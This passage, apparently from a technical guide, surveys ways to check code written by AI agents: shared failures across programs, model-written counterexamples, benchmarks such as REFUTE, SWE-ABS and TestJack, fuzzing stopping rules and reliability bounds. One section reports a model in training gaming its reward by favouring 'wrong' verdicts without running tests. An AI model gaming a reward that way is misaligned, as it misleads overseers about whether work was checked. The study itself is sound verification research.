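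Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Using another programming language didn't prevent the mistake. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

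Other disagreements came from the specification. Two ways of measuring an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires a comparison with a small tolerance, and rounding can make the two methods give different verdicts near the limit. A tolerance moves rounding disagreements to inputs near its edge instead of removing them, and a person may have to decide whether they matter.

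Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore removed most of the individual mistakes but kept the ones that two or more members shared.

Differential testing is less vulnerable to shared errors than voting is, because one program with a different output is enough to start an investigation. Suppose a tester compares one of the 21 faulty programs with a reference chosen at random from the other 47. The reference has a 57% chance (27 in 47) of being a program that never failed, in which case every failure shows up as a disagreement. A failure also shows up when both programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers.

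*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured shared failures more broadly, using 224 contest-style problems and 12 models, most of them small or old by now. About 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the share rose to 72%. This makes differential testing less reliable for an adversarial search, which deliberately looks for such inputs.

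When three solutions came from different models, a majority vote achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests it failed. Using a different model is therefore a better way to get a second implementation than changing the prompt.

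It is less clear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither settles how much current coding agents' errors overlap.

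Differential testing shouldn't settle disagreements by majority vote, because models often make the same mistake. In the legal benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. When the majority was wrong on one of those, at least one model disagreed with it, and a reviewer who investigated the disagreement could have found the mistake.

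If all the available programs may share an error, the check needs an oracle that doesn't depend on any of them. In the missile program, a simple property would expose the common mistake. A circle centred on one of the three points and reaching the farther of the other two contains all three, so the smallest containing circle can't be larger. In the example, a circle of radius 2 centred on (0, 0) contains every point, so an answer of 5 must be wrong even if every program agrees on it.

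## Counterexamples written by language models

A language model can read the task and the submitted code, guess where the code is wrong, and write an input to test that guess, whereas a random generator draws its inputs without regard to what might be wrong. Suppose an agent writes a function that reports whether two one-hour bookings of a room clash. The request says that one booking may start when another ends, but the function compares the times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it reports a clash between a booking at 9:00 and one at 10:00.

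If a generator picks both starting times at random, to the minute, only about one pair in 720 touches like this, so a run of 100 pairs misses the fault 87% of the time. A model that identifies the comparison can write a pair that exposes the fault on the first attempt.

The advantage grows when the input that exposes a bug needs a rare structure. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that writes inputs to break contest programs, such as trees shaped to maximize recursion depth. Models trained to reason at length did far better at this than other models. The attacking component in *Solvita* (2026) chooses one way to break a program and, if that fails, tries another, for up to three rounds by default.

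A counterexample needs an input that exposes the fault and the right answer for it. In the booking example, the input is the pair 9:00 and 10:00, and the right answer is "no clash". A model that overlooked the sentence about touching bookings might expect a clash, and its test would then accept the faulty function and reject a correct one. The evidence from 2026 suggests that models have become good at finding such inputs but still often get the answer wrong.

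### Finding an input that breaks the program

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that measures only the search for an input on which a wrong program fails. Each of its 324 problems pairs a task from the programming-contest site Codeforces with a wrong solution that someone submitted. The model writes a short program that prints an input. REFUTE checks that the input obeys the task's limits, then runs the wrong solution and a correct one on it. The model succeeds if the outputs differ, so it doesn't have to give the correct output itself.

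Sinha and colleagues selected programs with subtle mistakes. They gave priority to submissions that another contestant broke after they had passed all the organisers' tests, and removed any program that a minute of random inputs could break.

In February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples to 8.9% of the programs after seeing three worked examples. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. Seeing the correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%. Running code didn't reliably help either. With up to ten chances to run code before answering, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8% to 8.6%, but o3-mini fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. Running code did stop DeepSeek-R1 from submitting invalid inputs, which it had done on 45 problems.

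These figures exaggerate the gap between solving and refuting, because the benchmark selected wrong solutions that were hard to refute. The solving rate is also an estimate. The result is still discouraging for acceptance checks, because the two best models refuted about 4% of the programs that had passed all the organisers' tests. Those programs most resemble an agent's plausible patches.

By October 2026, models had become far better at this. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested models on 1,046 programs that had passed another contest site's standard tests but were later broken by a user. The best model broke 77.0% of them in a single attempt, without running any code, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. The best model broke 81.5% of all the wrong programs in the study, which included easier ones.

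The comparison with REFUTE is inexact. The programs came from a different site, and Deng and colleagues also counted inputs that made a program run out of time or memory, whereas REFUTE counted only those that produced wrong answers. These differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 77%. The models also don't seem to have been simply reproducing memorized submissions, because the best one found counterexamples for 92.0% of the wrong programs written for the harder problems in the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad.

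Smaller models can also learn to find counterexamples. An open model with 35 billion parameters found counterexamples to 16.1% of the wrong programs without tools and 40.6% when it could run code. After Deng and colleagues trained it on this task, it found them for 62.7%.

Their first attempt at training failed because it rewarded the model only for judging correctly whether a program was right or wrong. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by favouring "wrong" without testing anything. It went from running code about five times per program to less than once, and on new programs its verdicts were right only 56% to 58% of the time. In the final version, a correct "wrong" verdict earned 0.05 points by itself, and an input that broke the program earned another 0.75. Because a model can guess a verdict without testing, an acceptance check also has reason to require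 a failing input instead of relying on the model's opinion.

When two other models revised their contest programs, they usually scored higher with the trained model's written diagnosis than with the code that generated its counterexample. Adding the code to the diagnosis did not consistently improve their scores.

### Knowing the right answer

For REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues also asked models to write a random input generator and a slow, simple solution to supply the right answers, then search for an input on which that solution disagreed with the wrong program. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample, either because the model's own solution was wrong (86% of these cases) or because the input was invalid (14%). DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when it could use the correct solution instead of its own.

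Tests for whole projects have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran model-written tests on the known correct fix, and 65 of 105 (61.9%) failed. Some failed for simple reasons, such as a wrong import path, but others expected the opposite of the documented behaviour.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well agents' tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 project tasks, judging correctness by each project's official tests. Agents then wrote their own tests from the issue description. The table shows the results for four of the agents.

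| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every patch judged correctly and the bug reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

If 70 of 100 submitted patches were correct, then at these rates GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 35 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, and more than half of the patches they rejected would be correct. Claude Opus 4.8's tests would accept about 54 correct patches and 8 wrong ones. The better choice depends on whether one false acceptance harms the project more than several false rejections.

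One task was to fix the Caddy web server, which failed to start when its `default_bind` option listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test correctly failed on the old code and passed on the human fix. But it also required an error when the option was empty, which the issue didn't mention, so it rejected a correct patch. The test didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted another patch that the official tests reject. The issue doesn't mention the order either, so it is debatable whether that patch was wrong.

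The tasks were harder than average, because Lu and colleagues removed those whose bugs every test-writing agent could reproduce. The last column is also a very strict standard, since a task had about 133 patches on average and misjudging one meant failing the task. Scores were also low on an earlier benchmark with fewer patches per task, *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which required tests to accept the human fix and reject a handful of plausible wrong patches. The best result was 25.0%, from DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++ projects. It would have been 43.8% if the tests had only needed to accept the fix.

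### Strengthening tests with a known fix

If someone has already fixed the bug, the fix can settle what the right answer is. SWE-ABS, the system behind the estimate that about one in five plausible patches is wrong, uses a human fix at every stage:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the human fix and the project's tests for it, then writes new tests. It looks for tests that depend on details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. The human fix has to pass the result.
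2. SWE-ABS traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
3. The model writes mutants of the human fix, which pass the project's original tests but contain a subtle fault. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the fix.
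4. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant that behaves like the human fix fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The new tests rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 10 tasks for UTBoost, an earlier tool that also used a model to write extra tests.

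Most of the improvement came from letting a strong model write tests with access to the human fix. The initial tests strengthened 190 tasks. Tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. The coverage tests probably added little because running a faulty line doesn't always expose the fault. A surviving mutant is a specific mistake that the tests still miss, so the model can write a test for that mistake.

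One of the strengthened tasks was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The new method uses an environment variable, which has to be a string. The human fix converts the password to a string first, but patches from 25 agents didn't. Those patches passed the original test because it used only the password "secret", and they failed a test with a numeric password.

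It isn't obvious from the request that Django has to accept a number as a password, but here the human fix settles the question.

A human fix can also make tests too strict. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where the tests still required details specific to the human fix, even though SWE-ABS is designed to remove such requirements. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

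SWE-ABS is hard to use as an acceptance check, mainly because it relies on a known correct patch, which new work rarely has. A project could still use it to strengthen the tests for old bugs, so that later changes are less likely to reintroduce those bugs.

### Aiming tests at one submission

SWE-ABS writes its tests once per task, without looking at the patches it will judge. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads each patch and writes tests for the requirements the patch seems to violate. The system still needs a known fix, but it uses the fix only to check the expected answers and relies on the request to determine what to test.

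The reason for this division is easiest to see with sets. Let *T* be the behaviour that the existing tests check, *R* the behaviour that the request requires, and *F* the behaviour of the human fix. If the tests are fair and the fix is correct,

*T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *F*.

A useful new test checks something in *R* that is outside *T*. A model that writes a test from the request alone may get the expected answer wrong, and one that works only from the fix may test for something outside *R*, such as one programmer's choice of error message. TestJack therefore keeps a test only if it checks a requirement in the request, the human fix passes it and the submitted patch fails it. A second agent then compares the test with the request alone and discards it if it requires more than the request does.

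In one task, agents had to add stepped slices to a scripting language, so that programs could assign values to a list in reverse order. One patch passed the official tests, which all took the values from a separate list. TestJack assigned a list to its own reversed slice. The patch copied items one at a time from the list it was overwriting, so [1, 2, 3] became [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. A reader of the copying loop could predict this failure, but a test generator that always drew two separate lists would never trigger it.

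On five benchmarks, TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 patches that had passed the official tests (34.4%). A cheaper version examines only a random sample of the patches for each task and runs every confirmed test on the others. Because agents often make the same mistake, this version found 72.4% of the failures that the full version found on three of the benchmarks, at 15.4% of the cost.

The 34.4% depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, and found that 542 (40%) differed from the human fix on something the instructions mention. Two models screened these differences, and after a stricter review only 12 patches (0.9%) were confirmed as wrong. TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passing patches on the same benchmark. The audits used different patches and models, and Rajan treats the 12 as a minimum. But Rajan found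 differences in about the same share of patches as TestJack refuted, so much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from different standards for counting a difference as a fault.

### Hardening tests and fixes without a known patch

When no human fix is available, an agent can write its own test and check its fix against it, but both may rest on the same misreading of the request. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured this on 433 tasks with an agent that used GPT-5-mini. The fix and the test were both wrong on 19.9% of the tasks, 1.87 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. On another 80 tasks, the human fix passed the test, but the test was too weak to reject the agent's wrong fix.

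One weak test was for a SymPy bug that left out the brackets around a denominator. The test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string, so any other wrong output would pass. In a separate experiment, weak tests like this did not help an agent fix bugs, while stricter ones raised its share of solved tasks by 8.5 percentage points. Tests that rejected the human-written fix lowered the share by 3.6 points.

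*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* introduces CoHarden, a method that strengthens the test and the fix together:

1. The agent writes a test that reproduces the reported failure before it changes any code. At this point, there is no fix to which it could fit the test.
2. It writes a fix and revises the test, which has to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.
3. A model writes up to 12 mutants of the current fix. One might hide the symptom, for example, and another might handle only the input in the bug report.
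4. CoHarden runs the mutants against the new test and the test from the previous round. If more than 20% of the mutants pass the new test although the previous one caught them, the new test has become too weak. The agent then receives the surviving mutants and revises both the test and the fix.
5. The loop ends when the test has changed substantially without becoming too weak, or after five rounds.

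With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.4% when the same model wrote a fix and a test without these steps. Five rounds of ordinary self-revision reached 63.8%, so the extra attempts explain little of the improvement. Most of it depended on writing the test first, since the score was 62.4% without that step. With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden raised the score from 70.8% to 78.7%.

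Most of the gain came in the second round. The score levelled off after the third, possibly because the agent keeps revising the test and the fix together, so they can start to share mistakes again. If the current fix is based on a misreading of the issue, its mutants will be too.

Hardening also made the tests slightly less fair. The share that failed on the old code and passed on the human fix fell from 83.3% at the start to 78.9% at the end. CoHarden is therefore a good way for an agent to improve its work before submitting it, but a project that used these tests to decide whether to reject other people's patches would reject some correct ones.

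An acceptance check can reduce this risk by asking the model only for the input and using another oracle, such as a property or the old version, to check the output. If no other oracle applies, the model should quote the sentence in the request that supports its expected answer. In the bookings example, this could be the sentence that allows one booking to start when another ends. If the model can't find such a sentence, the requester should confirm the expected answer before the test counts as a reason to reject the work.

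### Counterexamples that a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, a program can verify a counterexample without a reference solution. To disprove a statement of the form "for every *x*, *P*(*x*)", someone has to name an *x* and prove that *P*(*x*) is false. The absolute value function, for instance, disproves the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, because it is continuous but has a corner at zero.

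Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to write the proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so an incorrect counterexample wastes computing time but can't lead to a false refutation of the formal statement.

Few ready-made problems of this kind exist, so Li and colleagues made their own from theorems with known proofs. Suppose a theorem says that any *x* with properties *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> also has property *C*. Dropping *H*<sub>1</sub> produces a bolder claim, and a counterexample to it is an *x* that satisfies

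*H*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) ∧ ¬*C*(*x*).

One method drops a condition from a theorem to produce a claim that may be false. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. Without the word "even", the claim becomes that no number greater than 2 is prime, and 3 disproves it. Some theorems remain true without the dropped condition, so the method doesn't always produce a false claim. The method generated about 575,000 candidate problems from 322,000 theorems.

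Any counterexample must also violate the dropped condition, as 3 does by being odd, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues therefore gave the models partial credit for proving that a proposed *x* violated the condition when they couldn't finish the main proof. On held-out problems, partial credit raised the first-attempt success rate from about 43% to 49%.

The trained models then tried 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, which another model had translated into Lean. They solved 222 on the first attempt, while the best existing model in the study solved 127. With nine attempts, they solved 302, compared with 224. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

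Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Some of the 1,058 translations contained errors, so Li and colleagues report the number of solved problems instead of a percentage. They also used counterexamples to find these errors. If a theorem is true but its Lean version has a counterexample, the translation must be wrong. Among 3,000 Lean versions of correct theorems that couldn't be proved as translated, their models disproved 174 on the first attempt, while the best existing model disproved 111.

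## When to stop searching and what finding nothing shows

When a search finds no counterexample, either the work is correct or the search missed the fault. If a fault shows on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a generator produces, one random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a fault shows on one input in 1,000, the 100 tests that Hypothesis runs by default miss it 90% of the time. A run of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time, and a run of 3,000 misses it 5%.

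### How common a missed fault could be

The same formula gives a limit on *p* after a clean run. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of *n* tests would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and using ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The bound is about 3% after 100 clean tests and 1.5 in 100,000 after the overnight run of 200,000 YARPGen programs on Claude's C compiler.

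The probability that *p* is below the bound also depends on how likely a fault was before the search, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A tester can choose the length of a run by dividing 3 by the failure rate the project can tolerate. If the project can tolerate one failure in a million inputs, the run needs three million clean tests. The right rate depends on how much use the software will get, because a fault that shows on a fraction *p* of inputs causes at least one failure in *m* uses with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *p* is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next *n* uses is about 95%. A clean run of 200,000 tests is therefore weak reassurance about a function that will process 200,000 inputs a day.

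The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the generator's distribution. If the generator produced only bills that divide evenly, the faulty bill-splitting function would pass a million tests. The bound would correctly put the failure rate for such bills below three in a million, but the function fails on 71% of bills drawn uniformly.

The bound also covers only failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle detects a share *s* of the wrong results, a clean run bounds *ps* instead of *p*, so the bound on *p* rises to 3/(*sn*).

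### Estimating how much is still new

Two clean runs of equal length have the same 3/*n* bound, even if one is still reaching new code and the other stopped long ago. Testers therefore also estimate the discovery probability, the probability that the next test reaches code no earlier test has reached. They use it as an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next test would reveal a fault not yet found.

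The usual estimate of the chance that the next test will reach something new comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of elements seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 images through an image reader, and five branches of the code are each reached by only one image. The estimated chance that the next image reaches a new branch is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The idea is that the number of elements seen only once indicates how much is rare enough to have been missed so far.

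The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on simulated code keys. In 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message uses a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate the chance of finding a new species. To see why this chance is an upper bound on the residual risk, we can count each path through the program as two species: the inputs on which it works and the inputs on which it fails. A search that finds no failures has seen only working species, so any failure would be a new species. The probability of finding a new species is therefore at least the probability of a failure. Splitting the paths doesn't change how many species the search has seen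 exactly once, so the estimate stays the same.

The estimate can still be misleading for simple code. Every bill takes the same path through the bill-splitting function, so after two tests no path has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. A rare fault could remain, and the 3/*n* bound allows for it.

In larger programs, the estimate is usually too high because the Good-Turing formula estimates how many new blocks of code the next test will reach, and blocks in the same section tend to be reached together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains this with an imaginary program that has a long, rarely visited section. After 99 tests, four blocks have been reached exactly once, so the estimate is about 4%. The 100th test enters the long section and raises that count to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

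Lee and Böhme's estimator counts tests instead of blocks:

discovery probability ≈ (tests that reached at least one block no other test reached) / *n*.

In the example, three of the 100 tests meet this condition, so the estimate is 3%. A fuzzer can keep the count without storing the coverage of every test. For each test, it lists the blocks that no earlier test reached, then removes a block from the list if a later test reaches it. The count is the number of tests whose lists aren't empty.

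Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight real programs, using a fuzzer without coverage feedback. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks had each been reached only once, by a total of 59 tests. When the fuzzer ran for as many tests again as in the whole first run, 58 of the new tests reached new code. Across the eight programs, the new estimator's median error was one-fifth of the old one's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would waste one-seventh as much time. For the database SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and the old one after almost 6 hours.

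Even the new estimate is far above the actual risk of a bug, because most new code doesn't contain one. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the old estimate. When tests are independent, 3/*n* is often a tighter limit on the probability of failure. In the FreeType run, it is about a twentieth of the estimated discovery probability, 59/*n*. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether to continue the same search.

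### Searches that learn as they run

These calculations assume that every test comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it keeps an input. In the earlier example of a file that must begin with FIMG, keeping an input with three correct letters raises the next test's chance of matching all four from one in 4.3 billion to one in 1,024. A million clean tests from the start of the run are therefore weak evidence of what the next test may find.

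Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the risk in such a run. A tester who trusts these estimators may stop when the run would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Corrections for this bias are still rough. One method estimates the discovery probability separately for each seed, then weights the results by how often the fuzzer chooses that seed. Lee and Böhme improved it by counting tests instead of blocks, but its estimates were still about 30 times too high on average. A simpler method, which counts only the blocks seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed, gave estimates at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. An estimate that is too low is worse for an acceptance check,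 because it ends the search early and may let wrong work through.

A check can avoid the problem by ending with a separate run in which the fuzzer no longer learns. The fuzzer freezes its corpus and chooses seeds and mutations at random with fixed probabilities. Only tests from this run count toward *n*, and the 3/*n* bound then applies to the inputs that the frozen fuzzer produces.

The formula also doesn't apply to counterexamples written by a language model, because they aren't drawn at random and may repeat the same idea, so passing ten of them doesn't establish the 30% bound. A better guide is how often the same model catches work known to be wrong.

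### When a generator stops finding faults

A long run without new bugs may mean only that the generator has found all the bugs it can. Groce and Regehr, in *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, describe a common pattern in which a fuzzer finds many bugs in a program and then almost none, until a different fuzzer finds many more in the same program.

Groce and Regehr give two reasons why a fuzzer may stop finding new bugs while some remain. The remaining bugs may be so rare under that fuzzer's distribution that finding them would take too much computing time, or the fuzzer may be unable to trigger them. Csmith, for example, never generates code that compares strings, so it can't find a bug in how a compiler optimises string comparisons. More computing time helps only with rare bugs, and not very efficiently. Groce and Regehr cite evidence that a steady increase in the number of distinct bugs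 found takes an exponential increase in computing power.

Their work on a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, shows how changing the generator can help. The fuzzer found a few bugs in early February and then nothing new for several days. Adding new kinds of mutation on 21 February exposed more. After that, more than a month of fuzzing, with over a billion compilations, found only a few bugs. The fuzzer's seeds had come from the compiler's syntax tests until May, when the team added the Solidity files from the rest of its test suite. This soon revealed several new bugs, some in a component the fuzzer had never reached.

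Even a small change to a generator can expose bugs that earlier testing missed. In 2019, LLVM compiled a million Csmith programs overnight without a crash or a miscompilation, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about three per million Csmith programs. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, suspected that Csmith's precautions against undefined behaviour were hiding bugs. Csmith wraps arithmetic in safety checks, which can prevent a compiler from applying some optimisations. Their version relaxes some of Csmith's rules and removes checks that prove unnecessary. It found seven new miscompilation bugs, five in GCC and one each in LLVM and Microsoft's compiler. Intensive testing with the original Csmith had found none of them.

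Coverage can help to recognise saturation, but imperfectly. If the search reaches no new code and finds no new bugs, it is time to change the generator. If it keeps finding bugs while coverage stays flat, the search is still useful and the coverage measure is too coarse. Coverage can also keep growing while the search finds no bugs, for instance when a fuzzer keeps finding new ways for a compiler to reject a malformed program. The Solidity fuzzer never ran out of new paths, so a check that waited for that would never have finished.

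Groce and Regehr also discuss splitting the search into several separate runs and stopping when all of them have covered the same code. This guards against one unlucky run, but not against a weakness that every run shares. Part of an acceptance check's budget should therefore go to a different generator or different seeds.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For some software, no practical amount of testing is enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

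Testers can't necessarily save time by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

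Software that runs rarely and is quick to test needs much less testing time. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days of testing for the same probability of failure over 10 hours. They exclude such programs from their conclusion because these are not usually real-time systems, but much of the work that agents do involves software like this.

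Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the standpoint of belief. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is and watches it run for *t* hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it survives another *u* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *u*).

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To be equally confident that it will run for a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure or start with good reasons to trust it.

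A good record on earlier work justifies only some of that trust. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An agent whose last 18 patches were all correct would have a 95% chance of getting the next one right, if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

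They also warn against assuming that a repair has worked, because it can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. When an agent revises its work after a counterexample, the count of clean tests should therefore restart from zero.

Faster computers have since made much longer test runs possible. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that longer runs make other doubts more important, such as whether the test harness and the oracle can be trusted. They also rejected the idea that their 1993 paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. That depends on the system and the available evidence.

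### How a clean search changes belief

People deciding whether to accept a patch usually want to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on how much submitted work is correct, how much wrong work the search catches, and how much correct work it rejects.

As an illustration, suppose 80% of the work that passes the fixed tests is correct, and the search rejects 70% of wrong work and 5% of correct work. Out of 100 such submissions, the search accepts 76 of the 80 correct ones and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Therefore, 92.7% of the accepted work (76 of 82) is correct, and 22% of the rejections (4 of 18) are mistakes.

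| Wrong work that the search catches | Accepted work that is correct | Rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92.7% | 22% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 40% |

If the search catches only 30% of wrong work, it raises the share of accepted work that is correct from 80% after the fixed tests to just 84.4%. The result also depends on how many submissions are correct before the search. If only half are, 76% of the work accepted after the stronger search would be correct.

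In general, if *c* is the share of submissions that are correct, *d* the share of wrong work that the search catches and *f* the share of correct work that it rejects, the odds that accepted work is correct are

*c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*).

In the first example, a search that finds nothing raises the odds that the work is correct from 4 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1. A second search that also found nothing would raise them to about 40 to 1 if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, so 97.6% of the accepted work would be correct. The two searches together would also reject almost 10% of correct work. Repeating a saturated search changes the odds very little, because it would miss the same faults again.

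A longer search raises *d*, but often slowly. Suppose half of the wrong submissions fail on one input in 100 and the other half on one in 100,000. Running 1,000 tests on each submission catches nearly all of the first group and 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. Running 10,000 tests raises the total only to about 55%. If 20 of every 100 submissions are wrong, the 9,000 extra tests per submission would catch about one more wrong submission in every 100. Whether that is worth the computing time depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do.

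A project can estimate *d* by running the check on mutants and on past patches that turned out to be wrong, and *f* by running it on work known to be correct. Mutants are easier to obtain, but a check may catch them more often than it catches the mistakes agents make.

### Refuting research hypotheses with a controlled error rate

The same problem arises when agents test scientific claims by running several experiments in turn, since an agent that keeps trying will eventually get an impressive result by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that limits how often this happens.

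POPPER tries to refute the opposite of the claim it is testing, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. If the claim is that a gene regulates a protein, the null hypothesis is that it doesn't. The system works in rounds:

1. One agent proposes an experiment whose result the null hypothesis would predict. It can see which data exist but not the values, so it can't choose an experiment because the data already look promising.
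2. A language model judges whether the prediction really follows from the null hypothesis, and sends irrelevant experiments back.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the prediction were true.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply across rounds. It accepts the claim when the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted rate of false validation. Otherwise it tries another experiment until its budget runs out.

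POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula *e* = *κp*<sup>*κ*−1</sup>, where *κ* is between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the product of the e-values also averages at most 1. A nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and keep its error rate within *α* = 0.1.

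In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells produce. The first experiment found nothing (*p* = 1) and lowered the product from 1 to 0.5. The next gave *p* = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. A third experiment produced no p-value, and a fourth gave *p* = 0.00047, which raised the product to 30.78 and validated the claim.

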